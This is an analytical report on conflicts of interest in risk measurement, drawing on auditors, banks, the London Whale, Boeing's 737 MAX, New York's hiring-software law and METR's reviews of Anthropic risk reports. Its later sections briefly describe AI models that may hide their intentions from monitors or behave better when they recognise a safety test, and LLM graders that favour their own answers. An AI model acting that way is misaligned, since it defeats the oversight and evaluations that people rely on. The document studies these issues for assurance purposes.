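Inventing a pollution reading is deliberate, but people can slant a judgement without meaning to. Much of an assurer's work is closer to judgement, such as deciding whether the evidence supports a developer's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for a potential investor. Excluding nine participants who withdrew their answers, those in the company's role approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those in the investor's role. They also valued the disputed items more favourably. The paper reports this second difference as not significant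 (p = 0.081), but its printed test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.046. The effect is modest, but the scenario was imaginary and the consent form's title, "Auditor independence and bias", had put participants on their guard.

In a second experiment, volunteers worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value. They earned $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned a share of their client's gains, and some depended on the client for further business, but these pay schemes did not significantly affect the private estimates.

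The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a third experiment, where every agent earned a flat fee, 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

Good faith doesn't cure this bias, because people can only correct for a slant they notice. Moore and colleagues think that arguing for one side makes that side's reasons come to mind more easily, even when the person later tries to be neutral. If so, a code of ethics that tells assurers to be objective will achieve little, and so will penalties for fraud, because both rely on biased people knowing they are biased.

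The laboratory studies have weaknesses. The second study had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay scheme, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay. No participant faced a lawsuit or a damaged career. Some agents may also have kept their private estimates in line with what they had already told their clients, regardless of what they believed.

However, experienced professionals who thought they were doing real work showed a similar bias. Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sexual offenders' risk of reoffending (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*). All reviewed the same files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those on the prosecution's side tended to give higher risk scores, although not every expert showed the bias, according to the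 Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

More recent results are mixed. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a witness's credibility for the defence, for the alleged victim's side or for the court. The overall ratings did not differ significantly. But participants on the defence's side gave more weight to evidence against the witness than those on the alleged victim's side, and a structured method for comparing hypotheses didn't help. The sample fell short of the planned 206, so the study could have missed a small shift in the ratings. An assurer's report could likewise reach a fair conclusion but give a one-sided account of the evidence.

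Otzipka and Volbert also point out that the bias in Murrie's experiment was stronger on the less standardised of the two scoring scales. That fits with the success of the Gujarat reforms, which dealt with readings that a second person could repeat with the same equipment. By the same reasoning, an assurer has little room for bias when recomputing a block rate from a fixed set of requests, but much more when deciding whether those requests were the right ones.

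### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The two main American agencies, Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P), stopped charging the investors who used their ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's changed in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

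*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's on bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bond higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. The agency or the issuer had most to gain from higher ratings on these bonds, so a general change in S&P's standards is an unlikely explanation.

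A higher rating may still be accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default once issuers paid them, and it therefore treats the rise in ratings as a sign of better information. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company that pays for its rating may share more information with the agency and also put more pressure on it. The history of bond ratings is good evidence that who pays affects the rating, but much weaker evidence that issuer payment makes the rating less accurate.

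Charging the users instead creates a conflict of interest too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which raters working for investors leaned towards their client's position, though less so when the company they rated had more sophisticated investors. An insurer or large customer that paid for assurance of an AI system could also prefer a particular result.

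Separation can also help when the same employer pays everyone. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

### AI models that grade their own work

AI developers often have too many test answers for people to read, so they use large language models (LLMs) to grade them. The grader may be the same model that wrote the answers, and its grades can be biased even though no fee is at stake. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over text from people or other models. The term doesn't imply that the model has a concept of itself.

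A model's preference for its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may deserve their high marks. Suppose a model gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival's answers 7. If human experts give them 7.5 and 7, half of the one-point gap reflects quality and half is bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this kind of comparison, using reference judgements as a proxy for an answer's true quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) adds a statistical model that separates how much a grader inflates the scores of its own answers from how much it inflates all scores.

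The size of the bias varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared several models on one set of difficult questions and found biases from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other graders did. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference of capable models is legitimate, because their answers are better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on tasks where the grader itself performed poorly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they made one, they favoured their own wrong answer more than weaker models did. This is especially serious in a safety test, because a model that can't tell why an answer is dangerous may both write it and pass it.

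Detailed marking criteria don't remove graders' bias toward their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether graders simply prefer text that they find easy to predict. Among the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means no bias) was still 1.48 on coding tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. On coding tasks, it reached 1.88 for answers that the grader correctly identified as its own.

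Hiding the author's name does not reliably stop a model from favouring its own answers. *UDA* reports that large models tend to favour their own answers more when the answers are anonymous than when the names are visible, while small models do the reverse. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that making the grader reason at length before it gives a mark reduces the harmful part of this bias.

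These experiments mostly concern the quality of answers, so we can only infer that a model would be equally lenient about whether its answers are harmful. Such leniency could substantially lower a risk metric. If 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of them produces a measured rate of 4.5%, and one that catches only 70% produces 3.5%. A developer can look for such a gap by having experts grade a random sample of the answers. Using another company's model as the grader avoids self-preference, but not errors the two models share.

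### Risks that nobody can re-measure

The Gujarat re-checks were possible because a college could send someone to the same chimney a few days later. Many AI risk metrics can be re-checked in a similar way. An assurer could rerun a random fifth of a developer's safety tests, or compare the developer's incident count with the raw logs. It would help to do this without warning, because a developer could tighten a filter for the week of a scheduled test. Plant owners likewise knew the dates of their regular audits and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days.

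Nobody can re-measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose one assurer puts it at 1 in 10,000 a year and another at 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% on the first estimate and 99.0% on the second, so after ten such years we would still know almost nothing about who was right and could not pay a bonus for accuracy.

Random assignment and payment from a central pool don't depend on knowing the true answer, so they could also be used for judgements about catastrophic risk. Some proposals for AI auditing would similarly change who pays. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that random assignment and central payment would work without re-checks, so the case for them rests more on the Italian reform and on the laboratory evidence that working for an interested party distorts judgement even when the person wants to be accurate. Planted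 faults, as in Rahman's scheme, could partly replace re-checks, but they only show whether assurers catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

Random assignment also requires a supply of competent auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the plants, all using standard methods to measure the same pollutants. Far fewer organisations can judge a test of biological misuse, and a new auditor would need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is complex. Somebody must also be willing to act on accurate reports. The owners who cut pollution in Gujarat were mostly those at risk of losing their power supply, and an AI developer that faces no consequences for an unfavourable report has less reason to change anything.

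## Observation: organisations that measured their own risk

Researchers can seldom randomise who checks a firm, so they more often compare the firm's own past risk figures with what happened. This comparison is most useful when a high figure would have hurt the firm and somebody recorded the outcome. Banks provide the largest samples, because regulators collect both their risk estimates and their losses. A failed trading strategy, an airliner and a city law on hiring software show in more detail how a check can fail, but not how often checks fail.

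The table shows that nearly all of these organisations already had checkers. The evidence is therefore mostly about weak checks, and gives little indication of what happens when there is no check.

| Case | Figure or judgement | Who produced it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | Chance that a borrower defaults | The bank | The bank, every year, and a supervisor who approved each model |
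| Bank trading | Value-at-risk | The bank | The bank and its regulator, by counting large losses |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Value-at-risk of one unit | An analyst who worked for the traders | The bank's model review group |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Safety assessment of a flight-control function | Boeing engineers | Boeing employees acting for the regulator, and the regulator |
| Hiring software in New York | Whether the law applies, and a bias ratio | The employer, then an auditor it hires | A city department |

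### Banks that estimated their own borrowers' risk

Banks lend money that comes partly from depositors and partly from shareholders. The shareholders' part, called capital, absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay, so regulators require a minimum amount. Banks generally find capital expensive, so they have a reason to want the minimum low.

Under rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight and needed capital worth 8% of the result. The standard method gave almost every unsecured company loan a weight of 100%, so a €100 loan needed €8 of capital. Banks with approved models could instead estimate the probability that the borrower would default within a year and put it into a formula that set the risk weight. At the median estimate of 0.38%, the weight was 65% and the same loan needed about €5.19 of capital. An estimate of 0.54% would have raised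 the requirement to €6.09.

Banks could use their own risk estimates to determine their capital only after supervisors had approved the models. Supervisors examined every model and required at least three years of prior internal use. In one sample of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted this approach, and each moved its loans to it one portfolio at a time. For several years, each bank's estimates therefore determined its capital for some loans but not for those still awaiting approval.

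In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) examined companies that had borrowed from two of the 45 banks at once, with one loan under each method. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default in the next year, so their estimates should have been similar. But the estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not.

A gap between two estimates doesn't show which one is wrong, so Behn and colleagues also counted defaults from 2008 to 2012. In each of the five years, borrowers whose estimates determined capital defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. For the loans still awaiting approval, the predictions were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. The error was largest in the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, where banks predicted that 0.06% would default and 0.53% did.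 If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of about 76%.

That total probably overstates the effect of incentives. The lowest quarter of the estimates accounts for €24.4 billion of it, and some of those will have been low by chance. Chance would also have made some of the highest estimates too high, yet even in the top quarter, defaults were 1.2 times the prediction.

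Two other findings suggest that incentives affected the estimates. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year. Banks also charged more interest on the loans with the lower estimates, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests that their lending staff had noticed a risk missing from the reported figures. The interest rates are less reliable than the other data, because Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment records for a small part of the sample.

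Banks could have underestimated risk without lying. Every model is too optimistic about some companies, and the bank whose model is most optimistic about a company may offer it the best terms and win its business. The estimates on new loans would then be too low even if each bank believed its own. The timing fits this explanation, since banks did not cut their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new method, and the underestimation was worse for loans they made after the reform than for those they made just before it. The higher interest rates fit it less well, because a bank that wrongly thought a company was safe should have charged it less. Behn and colleagues can't rule the explanation out, and they say they aren't alleging fraud.

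Capital and losses were further apart for banks that used the more flexible version of the method, which let them estimate the size of a loss as well as its probability. This counts against another possible explanation, that the rules were too rigid for banks to correct a failing model. But the comparison rests on simple averages and was too imprecise to hold up in a full statistical analysis.

The study suggests that an outside check is not enough. Government supervisors with no stake in the loans approved all of these models. But they examined the models one at a time, with few defaults to learn from in each, and they did not see the interest rates. The researchers found the pattern by pooling data from all the banks. They doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted their lending to those too.

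### Several banks, one loan

Large company loans in the United States often come from a group of banks, and regulators collect each bank's risk estimate for the same loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks on nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for that loan.

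Some banks consistently estimated a lower probability of default than others. The lowest bank's estimates were 25% below the median on average, and the highest's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the other banks'. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third.

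Plosser and Santos acknowledge a serious limit of this design. They compared the banks with each other and not with actual defaults, so the banks with low estimates could have been right. Some banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their official capital, although they had reason to settle on favourable models before the trial ended.

Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates fell relative to other banks' when its capital fell. A fixed difference in how relaxed banks are about risk can't explain this change. The pattern was stronger for privately owned borrowers, for which there is less public information to contradict an estimate. The estimates of thinly capitalised banks also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests that those estimates left out something the lenders knew. *Banks' Incentives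 and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), the published version, reaches the same conclusion.

The 15 banks produced their estimates separately, so their disagreement was informative. A supervisor who saw only one bank's figure would have had no reason to question it.

### Trading losses that exceeded the forecast

Loans take years to go bad, but a trading desk knows its profit or loss every evening. Banks summarise their trading risk with value-at-risk, a loss they should rarely exceed over a given period. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of $100 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, and each such day is called a breach.

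Breaches make the figure unusually easy to check. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk but have no more breaches, because the expected rate is one in 100 however risky the portfolio is. Too many breaches therefore mean the figure was too low.

Regulators use the same figure to set capital requirements. During the period studied, the requirement was a bank's ten-day value-at-risk multiplied by three, or by up to four if the bank had five or more breaches in the past year. Because this penalty came only after the breaches, if at all, a bank short of capital could report a low figure, avoid raising capital when it was most expensive, and hope that markets stayed calm.

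Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected figures from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, each bank should have averaged 0.63 breaches a quarter. The actual average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 after that. The banks overstated their risk in calm years and badly understated it during the financial crisis.

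A crisis surprises everyone, so the rise in breaches alone is weak evidence about incentives. Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity, the shareholders' part of its funding, was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had about 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, it had 4.35 more. Under some simplifying assumptions, a bank with equity that low understated its value-at-risk by about 20%, which would have cut its capital charge for trading by a fifth. In 2008 that charge averaged only 4.1% of the banks' core capital, but it equalled about half of their dividends.

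Bad modelling could also explain the link between equity and breaches, since banks that were less prepared for the crisis may have lost capital and suffered breaches for the same reason. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues looked at banks near the five-breach threshold. A bank that expects to cross it anyway has less to lose from further breaches. Banks with four to eight breaches in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because the first group contains only 24 observations and a bank whose model has just failed repeatedly may keep having breaches until someone fixes it. The link with equity is better evidence, though it comes from only 16 banks and one large crisis.

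Even this simple check depends on who supplies the data. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees, commissions and income from trades within the day, which value-at-risk is not meant to cover. For example, a desk with a value-at-risk of $100 million might lose $105 million on its positions on a day when it earns $8 million in fees. It would record a loss of $97 million and no breach. Their simulations showed that a faulty model can pass the test this way.

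### The London Whale

In 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on bets about the creditworthiness of companies. Other traders called the man behind the bets the London Whale because his positions were so large. Investigators obtained the bank's emails and interviewed its staff, and this evidence shows how a risk figure fell while the actual risk grew.

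The unit, the Chief Investment Office, invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In late 2011 senior managers told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the same measure that determines capital for loans. According to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to regulators from the senator who led the inquiry, the traders estimated that selling enough positions would cost $400 million or more. They bought offsetting positions instead. Between January and March 2012 the face value of the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

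The teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* recounts that in January the unit exceeded its value-at-risk limit on four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new model, which halved the reported figure from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without the traders selling anything.

The unit's staff had a respectable reason for wanting a new model, since they thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk. But the analyst who built the new model worked for the traders, had never built a value-at-risk model before and was under pressure to finish quickly. According to the Senate report, as quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the model had untested components and relied on someone uploading trading data by hand every day.

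One of its spreadsheets also contained a wrong formula that lowered the result, according to the bank's own inquiry, as reported in Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). To measure how much a price had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a value rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10 / 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet's was 10 / 210, or 4.8%. This halved every movement and made markets seem about half as risky. The new model differed from the old one in other ways too, so the error may not explain the whole drop.

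JPMorgan had a model review group, separate from the traders, whose job was to catch such mistakes. It approved the new model in January 2012. The bank's task force reported a year later that the reviewers had known about the manual spreadsheets and had accepted a promise to automate them. The reviewers had done little testing of the model against past results because the unit said it lacked the data. The task force also found some evidence that they had hurried because the unit was pressing them. Nine months before the approval, US regulators had told banks that model reviewers need the standing to force changes.

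So the bank's organisation chart included a second check, but it failed in practice. A reviewer who recalculated one day's price movements from the raw data would have found the wrong formula. The bank discovered the error only in May, after the losses had drawn attention to the portfolio, and went back to the old model.

A separate team at the bank had produced a much better warning. Its model estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress. At the end of February, the estimate for the Chief Investment Office was $6.3 billion, more than three times its level seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". The head of the team defended it, pointing out that the office had just added $33 billion of new positions. If the office had acted on the warning, it could still have avoided the very large trades of late March.

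The near match between $6.3 billion and the final loss is partly luck. The model estimated a worst case under stress, but the loss came in fairly calm markets, so the model may also have underestimated the risk. A correct value-at-risk figure would not have predicted the loss either, because it covers one day in ordinary conditions and these losses accumulated over most of a year. But a figure of $132 million would have kept the unit above its limit, and somebody would have had to decide how to respond.

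The bank's inquiry blamed error and haste, while the Senate investigators thought the bank had used some of its models to understate risk, and the same spreadsheet could result from either.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that the design meets its safety rules. The law allows the FAA to delegate much of this work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives reviewed designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing still paid their salaries and controlled their careers.

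The 737 MAX had a new flight control function, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading triggered it repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of the MCAS flight-control software and respond within about four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots needed more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, and the staff found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing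 survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA's staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. This failure is different from bias in a representative. By delegating most of the detail, the FAA had also lost much of the knowledge it needed to decide which details to take back.

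Not every inquiry blamed delegation. A committee of experts appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than replace it. Its strongest argument was that flying had become far safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash, including mistakes in maintenance and in the crew's response. No comparable aircraft was certified without delegation, so nobody can say whether the FAA's own engineers would have challenged the four-second assumption.

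An independent checker who depends on the company for information can be misled as easily as an employee can be pressured. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. The FAA group they dealt with was deciding how much training pilots would need, a decision the FAA had not delegated to Boeing. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in December 2020, but it gave the FAA more control over who serves as a representative and made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with representatives' work.

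### Employers who decided whether the law applied to them

The clearest evidence about AI among these cases comes from hiring. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or classifies applicants and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online.

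The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex and for each racial and ethnic group. The law is meant to put pressure on employers through publication. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can comply by publishing it.

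For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires.

The study can't show whether the 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. Some of the 391 presumably used no such software. Others may have used it and decided that a person still made the real decision, which takes the tool outside the law. The employer makes that judgement alone and doesn't have to publish it. An employer could also commission an audit, dislike the ratios and stop using the tool, or keep using it without publishing the audit. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". The 18 published audits are also a poor guide to the rest, because employers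 with bad ratios had the most to gain from posting nothing.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had the legal power and the responsibility to ask the employers directly. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors for the New York State Comptroller, an elected official, don't answer to the city. They then looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to *Enforcement of Local Law 144 – Automated Employment Decision Tools* (December 2025).

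Both sides reviewed the same companies, so the difference can't come from one side choosing worse employers. Most of it must come from how hard each side looked or what it counted. The department relied mainly on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't know to complain. The city's count of violations was, in effect, a risk metric for its own enforcement, and it stayed low partly because the department was not set up to find violations.

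The state auditors may have found more violations than the department partly because they were stricter. The Comptroller's 17 are possible violations that no court or tribunal has confirmed, and some of those employers might show that the law never covered their software. State auditors also have an interest in finding something, since a report that confirms the city's work attracts little attention. Even if half of the 17 proved unfounded, the auditors would still have found several times as many as the department did. Neither review tested the software, so it remains unknown how fairly these 32 companies' tools treated applicants.

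## Case records: outside reviews of AI developers' risk assessments

Some leading AI developers publish risk reports, in which they argue, with evidence, how large the risks from their models are. A risk report is more ambitious than a New York bias audit because it ends in a judgement about a whole danger, not just a ratio. But the developer still writes the report and usually produces most of the evidence.

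METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published several detailed outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although developers give it free access to their models. Most of the reviews concern Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's staff saw private material behind the reports, so they could judge how well the evidence supported the reports' conclusions.

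### A survey in place of a test

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered the danger that an AI model could automate scientific research, which might speed up work on weapons or on even more powerful AI. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, sets out Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research in any field. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for all fields because its staff understand it best. It then argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that a model close to automating research in any field would be able to do so.

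A developer would normally support such a claim with tests, but models already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work. Such saturated tests can't distinguish a model that barely manages the tasks from one that could do much harder ones. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. Anthropic sent direct messages only to the five people who first gave a different answer. It said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

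| Stage | Chance below 50% | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic presented the result | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ because one of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it is the company's interpretation of the answer, whereas the Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

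Following up with only one side can bias a count even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 people think the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Three believers and three doubters would then answer yes, making six. If the company asks only those six what they meant, it corrects the three mistaken doubters and the count falls to three. It never contacts the believer who answered no by mistake, so the count ends below the true figure of four.

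METR rated the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It also thought the survey's wording could have swayed people's answers. Staff could see from the title and opening lines that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

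### What fifteen answers can establish

Even if all 15 direct answers were accurate, the sample was small. Suppose a share p of comparable staff thinks the model meets the threshold. The chance that none of 15 randomly chosen people thinks so is (1 − p)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

At 95% confidence, the survey is therefore compatible with up to 18% of such staff thinking that the model met the threshold. If the person who never answered directly was the one in 16 who thought so, the upper limit rises to about 26%. If no one gave that answer, a survey of 50 people would lower the limit to about 6%, and a survey of about 300 would lower it to 1%.

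These percentages show how many people hold an opinion, not how likely the model is to have the ability. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have ticked the lowest box, yet a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher within three months is not very low. METR rated this a significant issue because the answers to this question alone were consistent with a risk anywhere between 0% and 50%.

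The staff could also be wrong. METR doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, partly because participants in its own early 2025 trial overestimated that effect by 40 percentage points on average. Taken alone, that trial slightly strengthens Anthropic's case, because if staff tend to overrate AI and still think it can't replace a colleague, their answer is more convincing. But METR was especially sceptical that respondents could answer a harder question about how much anyone could eventually get out of a model they had not used for long. The trial gives no reason to expect that people would overestimate that.

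A bigger survey would not remove errors that the respondents share. They worked for the same company and presumably used the model with similar tools. Under the survey formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to reviewers, 15 opinions whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones.

### A sound conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change a report's key conclusion, a significant one creates real uncertainty about part of the argument, and a critical one is likely to affect the conclusion. METR found several significant issues in this section but no critical ones.

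Two of METR's criticisms were unrelated to the survey. First, Anthropic had assumed, without argument, that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. Second, Anthropic had treated full automation of AI research as the point where danger begins. METR replied that progress might accelerate enormously before then, if AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research.

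METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original Risk Report alone. It based its agreement mostly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

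METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but the more useful half of its review concerns the basis for that conclusion. The IAASB requires whoever produces a figure to have a reasonable basis for it, and a conclusion can be correct without one. If Anthropic had run the same survey on a much stronger model, the lowest answer option would not have distinguished a 45% chance from a 1% chance.

METR's own reasoning also has a weakness. Public use can reassure people only after a release, so it can't support the decision to release a model, and it provides no evidence about a model that stays inside the company. The review was also slow compared with the pace of the technology. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April, and it had to note that its conclusions did not cover a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

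METR recommended that the survey offer an answer such as "below 1%", or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. Beyond surveys, it wanted Anthropic to report figures that might give earlier warning, such as its spending on AI research and improvements in the efficiency of its algorithms.

METR published two versions of the review. In the original, METR treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. It dropped the issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR tells readers to prefer the original. Keeping both is good practice because someone who read only the updated version could think Anthropic had counted correctly the first time.

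### Reviews of sabotage risk

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and mostly criticizes the reasoning behind that conclusion. For example, METR thought Anthropic had been imprecise about which tasks were too complex for the model to do while hiding its intentions, and so might have been overconfident about monitoring.

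In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also accepted the company's conclusion, here that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried in particular that the model might have behaved better in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. As in the later review, the model's public use made METR more confident, although the model had then been available for only weeks.

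METR agreed with Anthropic three times in a row, which could mean that Anthropic's conclusions were sound or that METR was inclined to accept them. There is some evidence against the second explanation, because METR criticised the arguments at length and named the outside facts on which its agreement depended. But catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check METR's verdicts against outcomes, the way Behn and colleagues checked the banks' estimates.

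Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team also wrote an internal review for the 2025 pilot, which the company published alongside METR's. METR received an unredacted draft, which helped it see what informed insiders doubted but also meant that the two reviews were not independent of each other. The overlap between them would have been more informative if METR had written down its own objections before reading the internal review.

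Anthropic also reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report internally and shared that review with METR. The report that METR assessed still contained the miscounted answer, so either the internal reviewers missed it or nobody acted on their objection. Someone who compared the survey's raw answers with the sentence that summarised them would have found the error.

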